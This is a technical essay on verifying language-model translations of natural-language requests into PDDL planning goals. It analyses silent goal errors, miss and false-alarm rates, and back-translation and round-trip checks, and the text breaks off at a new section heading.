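# Checking planning goals translated by language models before they are executed

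## How a request becomes a planning goal, and how a check on it is measured

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from a given situation to a desired one. A symbolic planner takes a formal description of the world, the available actions and the goal, and searches for a plan. Few people can write such a description, but language models more or less can. Researchers have therefore combined language models with planners, so that a person makes a request in plain words, the model translates it into a formal goal, and the planner finds a way to achieve it.

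Translation is the weak point, because a goal can be valid in the formal language and still not mean what the person asked for. Such a goal is *misformulated*, and a planner will achieve it just as competently as a correct one. Possible checks between translation and execution range from reading the goal back to the user to simulating the result. The important measures of any check are how often a wrong goal still gets executed and how much trouble the check causes when the goal is correct.

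### Domain, problem, goal and plan

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard formal language for planners. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998, mainly so that planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the parts that stay the same from task to task, which are the object types, the predicates (templates for facts, such as "this book is in that box") and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the task's objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal, a logical condition that the final state must satisfy.

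*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines the underlying model as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of goal states. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined when the action is not applicable there. A plan is a list of actions. It is *executable* if each action is applicable in the state left by the previous one, and *valid* if it is executable and its last state is in G.

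The goal condition fixes only G. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a goal of this kind specifies what state the world should be in but not which actions lead there. The planner chooses the actions and can decide anything the goal doesn't specify.

### Translate, then plan

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the pipeline. A human expert writes the domain file once. For each new task, GPT-4 receives an English description and one worked example (another description paired with its problem file), and writes the new problem file. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, then searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds, and the language model translates the plan back into English. The pipeline solved 90% of 20 block-stacking tasks, while GPT-4 planning by itself, also with an example, found a correct plan for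 30%. Without the worked example, the pipeline solved no tasks in any of the seven domains.

Those numbers are from 2023, and language models have since become much better at planning unaided. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) measured direct planning at up to 74.5% on their test set, while their adaptations of earlier PDDL-generating methods reached 45.3% at best. Their own generator beat both. So we can no longer assume that the pipeline has a higher success rate than direct planning. The remaining argument for it is that the planner's output comes with a guarantee.

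The model need not write the whole problem file. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 translate only the goal, and noted that people can read and verify a PDDL goal before it goes to the planner. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, take the same approach to video-game testing. An expert maintains one domain model, software can extract the starting state from the game, and the tester describes the goal in a sentence. This is the cleanest setting for studying checks, because if the domain and the starting state are right, only the goal can be wrong.

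### Why a sound planner makes a wrong goal dangerous

Liu and colleagues chose classical planners because most of them are sound and complete. A complete planner finds a plan if one exists, and any plan that a sound planner returns ends in a goal state. Both properties concern G, the set of goal states defined by the problem file. The states that the user would be happy with form a set G*. If G and G* differ, the planner's guarantee that the final state lies in G does not establish whether the user gets what they wanted.

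A plan validator doesn't catch a mistranslated goal. It takes a planning problem and a candidate plan and checks whether the plan solves the problem, as described in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022). The goal is part of the problem, so if the goal is wrong, the validator checks the plan against the wrong goal. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own system in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, where the planner and validator "only assess executability".

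Most LLM+P failures happened because GPT-4 left a fact out of the starting state, such as the connections between floor tiles, which made the problem unsolvable. These failures are inconvenient but harmless, since the planner produces no plan and somebody notices. When the goal is wrong but reachable, there is no such signal, because the planner produces a plan, the validator approves it, and the robot carries it out.

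### The books and the box

Take a household robot with one arm and the request "Put the books in the box, but keep the red one on the table." Two books, book-a and book-b, lie on the table, and red-book lies on top of book-a. There is a blue box and a white box. The user means the blue box. The domain has three actions: take a book that has nothing on top of it, lay a held book on the table, and put a held book in a box. The objects and the starting state look like this in PDDL:

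```
(:objects book-a book-b red-book - book
          blue-box white-box - box)
(:init (on-table book-a) (on-table book-b)
       (on red-book book-a)
       (clear book-b) (clear red-book) (hand-empty))
```

And this is the goal the user has in mind:

```
(:goal (and (in book-a blue-box) (in book-b blue-box)
            (on-table red-book)))
```

The shortest plans have six steps. In one of them the robot takes red-book off book-a, lays it on the table, and then moves book-a and book-b into the blue box, two steps each. Even here the word "keep" has lost a little in translation. The robot must lift the red book to get at book-a, and the goal permits that because it constrains only the final state. The commands that Xie and colleagues tested include "Put Book5 next to Book4. Do not move Book4.", where the difference matters more. A plain PDDL goal can require Book4 to end up where it began,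 but not that it stay put in the meantime. (Version 3.0 of PDDL added constraints on the states along the way.)

Now two wrong translations. **Error A** drops the condition on the red book:

```
(:goal (and (in book-a blue-box) (in book-b blue-box)))
```

**Error B** keeps all three conditions but names the white box:

```
(:goal (and (in book-a white-box) (in book-b white-box)
            (on-table red-book)))
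```

Both goals parse, and for both the planner finds a six-step plan that a validator will confirm, but they are wrong in different ways. Every state that satisfies the intended goal also satisfies error A, but so do some others. To free book-a, the robot has to put the red book somewhere, and moving it to the table, the blue box or the white box takes the same number of steps. Where the red book ends up depends on how the planner breaks ties, so the plan may still achieve the intended goal by chance.

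The goal is still wrong when that happens. Two goals are *equivalent* only if exactly the same reachable states satisfy both, so a goal with error A is not equivalent to the intended one, whatever the robot ends up doing. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating text into PDDL, applies a comparable standard to whole problems, which match only if they represent the same underlying planning task. Scoring a translation by the outcome of a single plan would count a wrong goal as correct whenever the plan happened to produce the intended result.

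A plan for error B cannot satisfy the intended goal by luck, because no state has the book in two boxes at once. Yet error B is a fair reading of the request, which mentions only "the box", so someone comparing the goal with the request, however carefully, would find nothing to object to. Catching the error takes information that only the user has. Rosa and colleagues use a language model as a critic of their translations, and they instruct it to prefer acceptance when the PDDL matches one reasonable literal interpretation of the text. Under that rule, the critic should accept error B.

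### Counting the wrong goals that get through

Let *p* be the share of requests whose translated goal is misformulated, and let *m* be the **miss rate**, the share of those misformulated goals that a check lets through. The **executed-error rate** is then the share of all requests for which the system executes a misformulated goal:

executed-error rate = *p* × *m*

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity for temporal logic, a family of formal languages for conditions that unfold over time. The paper calls it joint risk and defines it as the expected value of *g* · *z*, where *g* is 1 if the system accepts a translation and *z* is 1 if the translation is not equivalent to the reference formula. A request contributes zero if the system abstains, meaning that it asks or refuses instead of executing. The definition doesn't depend on temporal logic, so applying it to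 PDDL only requires replacing the equivalence test used to determine *z*.

The cost side needs a number of its own, because a system that refuses everything has an executed-error rate of zero. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct goals that a check stops or sends back. Suppose that *p* is 5%, which is close to what Balyo and colleagues found for models of mid-2025, and that a check has a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10% (both figures are invented for illustration). Of 1,000 requests:

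| | Executed | Stopped or sent back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misformulated goals | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct goals | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| All goals | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The check reduces the number of wrong goals the system executes from 50 to 20, for an executed-error rate of 2%. Papers sometimes instead report the share of executed goals that are wrong, which is slightly higher (20 in 875, or 2.3%) and easy to confuse with the first figure. The check also sends back 95 correct goals, so about three out of four interruptions are unnecessary. That share rises as the translator improves. At *p* = 1%, the same check would stop 6 wrong goals and 99 correct ones.

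The miss rate *m* depends on which errors the translator makes, so changing the translator can change both *p* and *m*. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong goals resemble error A, with a condition missing, and 20 resemble error B, with the wrong object. A check that catches all of the first kind and none of the second has a miss rate of 40%. If a new model never drops a condition but still makes the 20 wrong-object errors, the share of misformulated goals falls from 5% to 2% and the miss rate of the unchanged check rises to 100%, but the system executes as many wrong goals as before. A miss rate measured on one translator's errors may therefore be a poor estimate of the miss rate on another's.

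Measured miss rates for PDDL are scarce, but Rosa and colleagues give enough data to compute one. They inspected 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand. The critic had accepted 3 of the 7 problems that were unfaithful to the description, a miss rate of 43%, and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones, a false-alarm rate of 47%. At *p* = 5%, those rates would mean about 21 wrong goals executed and 447 correct ones sent back per 1,000 requests, which users would not tolerate for long. However, the sample is tiny and covers whole problem files, not just goals, and the critic was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The sample was also stratified, so 7 in 24 is not an estimate of *p*.

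### Four checks, and a limit they share

The system can paraphrase the formal goal in plain words (a back-translation) and ask the user to confirm it, for example that book-a and book-b should end up in the white box. It can ask a clarifying question about something on which the possible goals differ, such as which box the user means. It can use repeated translation, where the model translates the same request several times, and treat the translation as suspect if the resulting goals are not equivalent. It can also run a simulation that shows the user the plan or the final state, perhaps with the red book in a box, before the robot moves.

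Some planning systems already do part of this. The goal translator in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), for example, returns a formula with a "reverseTranslation" in English, although the formula is in a temporal logic and is not a PDDL goal. Rosa and colleagues still list explaining the PDDL to the user, and revising it after clarification, as open work. Much of the evidence on these checks therefore has to come from related formal languages, such as temporal logic, statutes encoded in logic, formal mathematics and database queries.

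All four checks compare the goal with something the user says or accepts, or with other readings of the user's words. None of them can correct a mistaken wish. Suppose the user asks for the books to be put in the blue box, forgetting that the box is going to the charity shop tomorrow. The translation is right, the user confirms the paraphrase, the simulation looks as expected, and the books are given away the next day. In the table above, this request would be among the 855 correct goals that the system executed.

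## Which goals are mistranslated, and what parsers and planners already catch

The parser and the planner already check a translated goal, with no effort from the user. The parser rejects a goal that breaks the rules of PDDL, and the planner finds no plan when no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Any further check only has to catch the errors that get past both.

### Sorting the errors

The table sorts mistranslations by what is wrong with the goal. The examples use the household robot from the previous section, with its three books and two boxes.

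| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | A closing bracket is missing | The parser |
| Invented object | `(in book-c blue-box)`, when there is no book-c | A check against the list of objects |
| Impossible goal | `(in book-a blue-box)` together with `(in book-a white-box)` | The planner, which finds no plan |
| Dropped condition | Error A, which leaves out the red book | Nothing |
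| Added condition | The user wants book-b in the box, and the goal puts book-a there too | Nothing, unless the addition makes the goal unreachable |
| Wrong object | Error B, which names the white box | Nothing, unless the object has the wrong type or is out of reach |
| Wrong order or scope | "Keep book-a and book-b out of the white box" becomes `(not (and (in book-a white-box) (in book-b white-box)))`, which allows one of them in | Nothing |
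| No vocabulary | "Put the books in the box with their spines up" | The parser, if the model makes up a predicate for spines; nothing, if it leaves the spines out |

Some parsers check only brackets and keywords, so Rosa and colleagues add a domain check. It confirms that the file declares every object and that every predicate exists in the domain and has the right number and types of arguments. Type checks rule out `(in blue-box book-a)`, because the first argument of `in` must be a book. They can't catch a stack in the wrong order, because `(on a b)` and `(on b a)` are both well formed.

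The domain check catches an invented object only if the list of objects doesn't come from the model. In a pipeline like LLM+P, the model writes the whole problem file, so it can declare a nonexistent book-c, place it on the table in the starting state, and make fetching it the robot's goal.

Whether a parser or planner catches an impossible goal also depends on the domain. *LookPlanGraph* (2025), a paper on robots that follow household instructions, lists a goal, generated by an LLM+P pipeline, of putting a carton inside a floor. If the domain distinguishes containers from other objects, that goal fails the type check or is unreachable, but if the action for putting things away accepts any object and any place, the planner will find a plan for it.

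The errors a parser reports are also the easiest to fix. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (ICAPS 2026 workshop), Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine models write about 100 domain files each and returned the error messages to them for up to three rounds. With a pipeline that writes one action at a time, the share of valid files rose from 65% to 93%. Syntax errors and undeclared names mostly disappeared, but type mismatches persisted. Domain files are longer than goals and harder to write. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more direct method, which restricts the model's output at each step to what the grammar permits, and suggests extending it to argument types. Neither method helps with a well-formed goal that has the wrong meaning.

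### What a failed search tells us

A failed search is less informative than a syntax error. The goal may be contradictory, the starting state may lack a fact, or the user may have asked for something impossible, in which case the translation was right. The planner may also have run out of time, which doesn't show that the goal is impossible. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing object declarations, inconsistent predicates and incomplete initial facts as faults that validation and solving reliably expose, but the first and last of these are outside the goal.

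The failure message can even do harm if the model uses it to repair its own output. A model told that its problem has no solution can fix the mistake, but it can also change the problem until it has a solution. Rosa and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini revise its files up to twice whenever the parser, the domain check, the planner, a plan validator or a critic model objected. On 60 problems about depots, logistics and satellites, the revisions raised the share of files that passed every check from 40% to 42% (one more file), but lowered the share that matched the reference file from 67% to 57% (six fewer). A file can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the description. The critic probably also contributed to the drop, because it rejects many good files.

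### How GPT-3.5 got goals wrong

The percentages that Xie and colleagues measured with GPT-3.5 are out of date, but their tasks show how the silent errors arise. In one task, the model wrote goals for stacks of coloured blocks from descriptions that named each block and what it stood on. It succeeded on 98.67% of 300 instances under a strict standard, which required the goal to put the blocks in the right order and to state that the bottom block was on the table and the top one had nothing on it.

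In another task, the descriptions listed the blocks in each stack either "from bottom to top" or "from top to bottom". Success fell to 52.17% of 600 instances because the model got the order wrong when the list ran from top to bottom. If half the descriptions ran each way, this rate suggests that the model failed on nearly all the top-to-bottom ones. A reversed stack is also possible to build, so a planner will produce a plan for it.

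Success was lowest, at 14.5%, when several blocks had the same colour and the description said only "a red block". In most cases the model picked the right blocks but put them in the wrong order.

In some household tasks, the model had to work out which object the user meant. It got 96% of the goals right for requests like "Move KeyChain1 to the box with two books", and 74% with three books. It got 53% right when the request was to put something on "the sofa with Book2" and the book was in a box inside another box on that sofa.

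The model often added unnecessary conditions when the request was vague. For "Clean up the kitchen", 90% of the 20 goals contained the required conditions, but only 35% contained them and nothing unnecessary. For "Put Book5 next to Book4", the model wrote a goal that placed both books in a new location, unless the request said not to move Book4. Xie and colleagues call this technically correct but possibly not what the user intended, and the same is true of many of the errors that a planner can't expose.

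The model also rarely questioned a request. When the researchers asked for two oranges on the table in a scene without oranges, it invented `Orange_1` and `Orange_2` and used them in the goal. When they asked for "a sliced plate", it wrote a goal that required the plate to be sliced, although it answered "No" when asked directly whether a plate can be sliced. After they instructed it to ask a question if the request was not achievable, it pointed out that there were no oranges but still didn't object to slicing the plate.

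Reversed stacks also appear in work after GPT-3.5. *UniDomain* (2025), which describes a robot planning system that learns its domain from demonstrations, attributes 13.3% of its planning failures to misread goals, such as a reversed stacking order. A larger share, 33.3%, occurred because the domain lacked an action or predicate that the task needed.

### Requests that the domain has no words for

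To test the vocabulary problem, Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planning to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. In the given domain, PDDL could express 45 of the goals, such as "Reduce the gun's total ammo to zero", but not the other 45, such as "hide under a staircase", "jump ten times" and "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun".

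The shotgun example shows how such a request turns into a wrong goal. The domain includes weapons, ammunition and health. To comply, a language model might write a goal in which the bot is dead and the player has a shotgun, and the planner can satisfy that goal by having the player shoot the bot with a pistol. The model should instead refuse the request and explain why.

Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the 90 goals. Each wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the inexpressible requests (false positives) and refused up to three of the expressible ones (false negatives). The paper does not list wrong goals for expressible requests, but we can calculate how many there were. The correctness scores are rounded to whole percentages, and each matches only one possible count out of 90. GPT-4.1's 92% means 83 correct responses and 7 errors. Of those errors, 4 were false positives,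 2 were false negatives, and the remaining 1 was a wrong goal for an expressible request. Including the false positives, GPT-4.1 produced 5 well-formed wrong goals.

| Model | Errors in 90 | Wrongly refused | Goal for an inexpressible request | Wrong goal for an expressible request | Well-formed wrong goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| o3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
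| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Claude Opus 4's fifth error was invalid syntax, the only such error from any model. Three to five wrong goals in 90 is 3.3% to 5.6%. These figures are upper limits on the rate of silent errors, because the evaluation did not run a planner on the wrong goals, and some may have been unreachable, which a planner would have caught.

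They also depend heavily on the make-up of the test. Across all six models, 18 of the 23 wrong goals answered inexpressible requests, and half of the requests were inexpressible because the researchers balanced the set that way. All 45 of those come from just two games, a shooter and a strategy game. Nobody knows what the share would be for a household robot. From the totals, a model wrote a wrong goal for 6.7% of inexpressible requests (18 in 270) and 1.9% of expressible ones (5 in 270). If a share *q* of real requests is inexpressible, the share *p* of requests with a misformulated goal is

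*p* = *q* × 6.7% + (1 − *q*) × 1.9%

This gives 4.3% for the test set, where *q* is one half. With the same models, it would be 2.3% if only one request in ten were inexpressible.

As a check, the prompt for these models already listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and told them to say so and explain. With this prompt, they declined about 93% of the inexpressible requests, but they also refused 3% of the expressible ones. An earlier version without the reasons produced many more false positives, though Balyo and colleagues don't say how many. As with the oranges, the models were much better at declining when the prompt told them when to do it.

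### How to decide that two problems are the same

Counting wrong goals requires distinguishing them from correct goals that are written differently from the reference. Balyo and colleagues compared each output with reference goals, and a PDDL expert reviewed the outputs that did not match. *Planetarium* automates the comparison, and several later studies use its method.

Take three blocks, a, b and c, all on the table at the start, and a request to put a on b and b on c. Here are two possible goals:

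```
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))

(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c) (on-table c)
            (clear a) (arm-empty)))
```

The second goal adds three conditions, but they already hold in any reachable state that satisfies the first. Block c can't be on a or b, which are above it in the same stack, so it must be on the table. There are no other blocks, so nothing can be on a and the robot's arm must be empty. Only one reachable state satisfies the first goal, and it also satisfies the second.

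If the problem has a fourth block, d, which also starts on the table, the second goal still allows only one state, with d on the table. The first allows four, because d can be on the table, on top of a, underneath c or in the robot's hand. The same two PDDL goals are equivalent in one problem but not in the other, so comparing their text isn't enough to determine whether they are equivalent.

*Planetarium* handles this in three steps. It first turns each problem into two graphs, one for the starting state and one for the goal. Every object and every fact is a node, and edges link each fact to its objects. *Planetarium* then adds to the goal graph every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states, using rules much like the reasoning above. Finally, it joins each problem's two graphs and tests whether some one-to-one matching of objects turns one problem's joined graph into the other's.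 Someone has to write the rules for the second step separately for each domain, and so far they exist for stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

Matching objects makes sense when the model chooses its own names, since a problem about x, y and z can be the same as one about a, b and c, but it is too lenient for a fixed set of real objects. In the three-block example, the blocks differ only in name at the start, so a goal with the stack upside down (c on b and b on a) counts as equivalent. Error B would also count as correct, because the robot's starting state contains no facts about either box, and exchanging the two boxes turns the wrong problem into the right one. A comparison of goals for a real robot has to keep the names fixed. Results based on the lenient rule may overstate how many translations are right, by an amount that depends on how symmetrical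 the test problems are.

### How many wrong problems get past the planner

In 2024, 96.1% of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote for *Planetarium* parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on about 13,200 tasks from the same benchmark, and the best got about 32% right. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of files that parsed but was among the worst on equivalence. Those early figures understate how well the models understood requests, because many of the errors came from ignoring the given domain. Models repeatedly added object types to domains that have none, and accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored this error.

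*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, from August 2026, still gives an outdated figure for the semantic correctness of PDDL, 24.8% to 34.2%. Rosa and colleagues, in another ICAPS 2026 workshop paper, tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems from the benchmark, with up to two revisions each. GPT-4.1-mini reached 27%, or 42% with a worked example in the prompt. GPT-5.5 reached 93% without the example and 98% with it, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% both times. Most of the improvement isn't due to the revisions, since Claude Opus 4.7's first attempts were already right in 97% and 98% of cases.

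These numbers also show how good solvability is as a check. If we assume that every equivalent problem was solvable, the miss rate of the parser and planner together follows from the published percentages:

| Translator | Not equivalent to the reference | No plan found | Plan found | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 75.2% of files | 5.6% | 69.6% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44 of 60 | 21 | 23 | 52% |
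| GPT-4.1-mini, with example | 35 of 60 | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 59 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, with example | 1 of 58 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Five errors are far too few to establish a miss rate for GPT-5.5. But the miss rate could plausibly rise as translators improve, because a model that rarely makes mistakes has probably stopped making the crude ones that a planner exposes. The other checks in the pipeline, including the critic, also missed all five errors. In the run with the example, they rejected only one file, which matched the reference.

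The table covers whole problem files, so it probably also overstates the share of errors the planner would catch when the model writes only the goal. In that case, the model can't leave gaps in the starting state, which are errors the planner can expose.

A translation can also omit a condition that belongs outside the goal. In PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language that adds numbers and durations, a problem file can specify what the plan should minimise. In one example from Rosa and colleagues, the task is to get a soil sample with as few battery recharges as possible. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the right goal but left out the instruction to minimise recharges, and the file passed every automatic check. On such problems, even Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference in only 22% to 25% of cases, while 93% to 100% of its files passed all the checks. Many of the mismatches may be harmless because the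 match has to be exact, but the checks can't separate those from real errors.

With no errors in 60 problems, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The descriptions also come from templates and stay close to the PDDL, with sentences such as "b1 is on the table", which is not how people talk. The requests that Balyo and colleagues collected are much closer to what a user would type, so their 3% to 6% error rate is a better starting point for *p*, although newer models would probably do better on the same 90 goals.

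## Turning the goal back into words and comparing by machine

The errors that get past the parser and the planner are differences in meaning between the goal and the request. A solver can compare two formulas but not a formula with an English sentence. Back-translation avoids this problem by turning the goal into a sentence. The system can show that sentence to the user, compare it with the request automatically, or translate it back into PDDL and compare the two goals. All three checks depend on how the system words the sentence.

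### Templates and language models

A template system stores one phrase for each predicate. For the household robot, `(in ?b ?x)` becomes "?b is in ?x", `(on-table ?b)` becomes "?b is on the table", and fixed words stand for `and`, `or` and `not`. For error A, the goal that leaves out the red book, the template produces:

> book-a is in blue-box, and book-b is in blue-box.

Each phrase in the paraphrase comes from one condition in the goal, so the red book can't appear there. The paraphrase can still be wrong if somebody wrote a bad phrase for a predicate, but an expert can check the phrases once for the whole domain.

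A language model that receives both the request and the goal might instead write:

> Both books go in the blue box, and the red one stays on the table.

This reads better, but the goal contains no condition on the red book. The model took the second half of the sentence from the request, which hid the error. A user who confirms this sentence is only confirming their own request, and a program that compares it with the request will find a perfect match.

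The paraphraser should not see the request, or any conversation that contains it, so that its paraphrase depends only on the goal and a mismatch with the request is evidence about the goal. A paraphraser that has seen the request may repeat it, producing a match even when the goal is wrong. The paraphraser does need the list of objects and a description of each predicate.

A model that can't see the request can still leave out details when it puts the formula into words. The formula for the scope error, `(not (and (in book-a white-box) (in book-b white-box)))`, allows one of the two books in the white box. A model could easily shorten this to "The books are not in the white box", which wrongly rules that out. A template would give "it is not the case that both book-a is in white-box and book-b is in white-box", which is accurate but hard to read.

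Another weakness of templates is that the reader has to notice what the paraphrase leaves out. The system could list any object that the request mentions but the goal doesn't, for example "No condition on red-book". This requires a program that matches words in the request to objects, but the program can run after the paraphrase is finished, so it can't influence the paraphrase.

### Two interfaces that put planning files into words

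Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, built an early interface of this kind for actions rather than goals. GPT-4 wrote the PDDL actions and had to describe each new predicate in English. The system used those descriptions to put each action into words, so that people who don't know PDDL could inspect it. This is partly a template method, but the model wrote the phrases.

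The wording of such phrases matters. One of GPT-4's predicates is true if an object is "in or on" a piece of furniture. A user who wants a mug in the cupboard can tell from this phrase that the domain doesn't distinguish between inside the cupboard and on top of it. A smoother paraphrase, such as "the mug is in the cupboard", would hide this.

GPT-4 made 59 errors in the PDDL for three domains, 3 of them in syntax. It corrected the other 56 after 59 feedback messages in plain English. Graduate students with expertise in PDDL found the errors, annotating the PDDL itself, so the experiment shows that a model can apply corrections but not that readers of a paraphrase would notice the errors. With the corrected domains, a planner solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics tasks. The only failures came from mistranslated goals, which nobody had reviewed in words.

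The framework in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* offers two ways to enter a goal, both of which produce temporal logic rather than PDDL. In the first, the user picks a template, such as loading one package before another into a truck, and then selects the packages and the truck. Each template already pairs a sentence with a formula, so the user reads what the goal means before creating it, and the formula does not need to be translated back into words. However, users can only express goals that fit an existing template.

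The second way is free text. A single call to GPT-4.1-mini receives the user's words, the predicates and the objects, and returns the formula, a reverse translation and a short name. The model that may have misread the request therefore writes the reverse translation with that request still in its input. A separate call that receives only the formula would avoid this with little overhead.

The short name can also leave out important details. The model is prompted to use as few words as possible, and the interface labels the goal with the name it produces. In one example, the user asks to "deliver p2 before p0", and the reverse translation is that p0 is not delivered to lopez until p2 is delivered to jones. The model had to infer those addresses from the planning task, so they are the part most worth checking, but the short name contains neither. The researchers switched the goal translator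 off during their user study and didn't evaluate it, so it is unknown how much any of this matters in practice.

### The round trip

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, take the comparison out of natural language altogether. They worked with statutes encoded in first-order logic, not with PDDL: 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The method has four steps:

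1. A language model translates the rule into a formula, using a fixed vocabulary of predicates.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another separate call, it translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other is false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

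If a rule fails, a model examines the rule, the paraphrase and both formulas to identify the first step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, reruns the later ones and compares the formulas again, up to three times.

Before any repair, the share of rules that passed ranged from 44.7% (traffic, with Claude Opus 4.6) to 67.1% (wildlife, with GPT-5.2). After repair, the range was 78.9% to 85.7% when the same model did every step. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations, the share rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

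A pass only means that the two formulas agree. To see whether they also agree with the law, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each rule with its paraphrase. They used a natural language inference model, a small model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and counted a rule as drifted if the model classed the paraphrase as contradicting the rule or unrelated to it. After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as frequent among rules that failed the check as among those that passed. Averaged over all the repair methods they tried, about 16% of the passing rules had still drifted.

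The drift measure is noisy. It compares the rule with the paraphrase, so a bad paraphrase of a correct formula counts as drift, and the inference model was not trained on legal text. The researchers added a small human evaluation, in which one of them, who has training in formal methods, judged 25 formulas by Claude without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 1 was not fully faithful to the rule. Of the 11 that had failed, 3 were not fully faithful and the other 8 were. All four faulty formulas were mostly right but had one wrong detail, such as a bound or a qualifier. One such error would be enough to misformulate a planning goal.

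The published counts allow us to work out miss rates and false-alarm rates, which the paper does not report. The first two rows below add up the four runs (two models on two sets of rules) and treat drift as the error:

| Standard for a wrong formula | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, before repair | 45% (39 of 86) | 40% (148 of 367) |
| Drift, after repair | 71% (57 of 80) | 14% (52 of 373) |
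| Human judgement, 25 formulas | 25% (1 of 4) | 38% (8 of 21) |

The 25% in the human row comes from only four faulty formulas, so it could easily be far off. The researchers also chose the sample by verdict, but weighting it by how many of Claude's rules passed and failed before repair only changes the figures to 21% and 43%. If the human row's rates held for planning goals, and 5% of goals were wrong, the system would execute about 12 wrong goals per 1,000 requests and send back about 360 correct ones.

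Amrollahi and colleagues describe agreement between the two formulas as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. The eight good formulas that failed show that agreement isn't necessary either, because the paraphrase or the second translation can go wrong when the first translation is right.

Repair lowered the false-alarm rate but raised the miss rate, and I think the reason is fairly simple.

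Only a repair to the first step changes the formula that the system would use. In Claude's runs, 25% of the traffic diagnoses and 32% of the wildlife diagnoses pointed to that step. The other repairs rewrote the paraphrase or the second formula until the two formulas agreed, which turned failures into passes without changing the first formula. Across the four runs, repair increased the number of passing rules from 258 to 378, and the number of those with drift from 39 to 57.

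### Why a dropped condition passes

Here is the round trip for error A:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Request | Put the books in the box, but keep the red one on the table. |
| First translation | `(and (in book-a blue-box) (in book-b blue-box))` |
| Paraphrase | book-a and book-b are in the blue box. |
| Second translation | `(and (in book-a blue-box) (in book-b blue-box))` |
| Comparison | Equivalent, so the goal passes |

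The first translation drops the condition on the red book, so the paraphrase lacks it too, and the second translation cannot recover it. Error B passes the check for the same reason, since the white box appears in both translations and the paraphrase. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give a dropped condition as their example.

Their data also show some sign of this. Besides contradictory and unrelated paraphrases, the inference model had a category for paraphrases weaker than the original rule, and many lost requirements should fall into it. Weaker paraphrases made up 10.7% of the passing rules and 9.7% of the failing ones. The round trip gave practically no warning of these losses, and the drift figures don't include weaker paraphrases.

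More generally, if the paraphrase and the second translation are both accurate, the second formula is equivalent to the first whether or not the first was right, so the round trip cannot detect an error. It catches an error in the first translation only when a later step also goes wrong, which probably happens more often with rules that are difficult at every step. In the scope error, for example, if the model paraphrases the goal as "The books are not in the white box", the second translation will forbid each book separately and the comparison will fail. The system then catches the wrong goal only because the paraphrase was also wrong. The goal would pass if it were paraphrased with the accurate template wording.

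This makes the method less promising for PDDL goals than for statutes. Many of the rules on which every repair method failed had nested conditions, exceptions or thresholds that depend on other quantities, while a typical planning goal is a short list of facts. A paraphrase such as "book-a is in blue-box" also closely resembles the descriptions in *Planetarium*, which Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always translated correctly on the first attempt. With such a model, a round trip on planning goals would probably produce few false alarms but also catch very few errors, though Amrollahi and colleagues did not test PDDL.

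The solver would need replacing too, because a purely logical comparison would flag harmless differences like the one between the two block-stacking goals in the previous section.

### Matching the paraphrase to the request clause by clause

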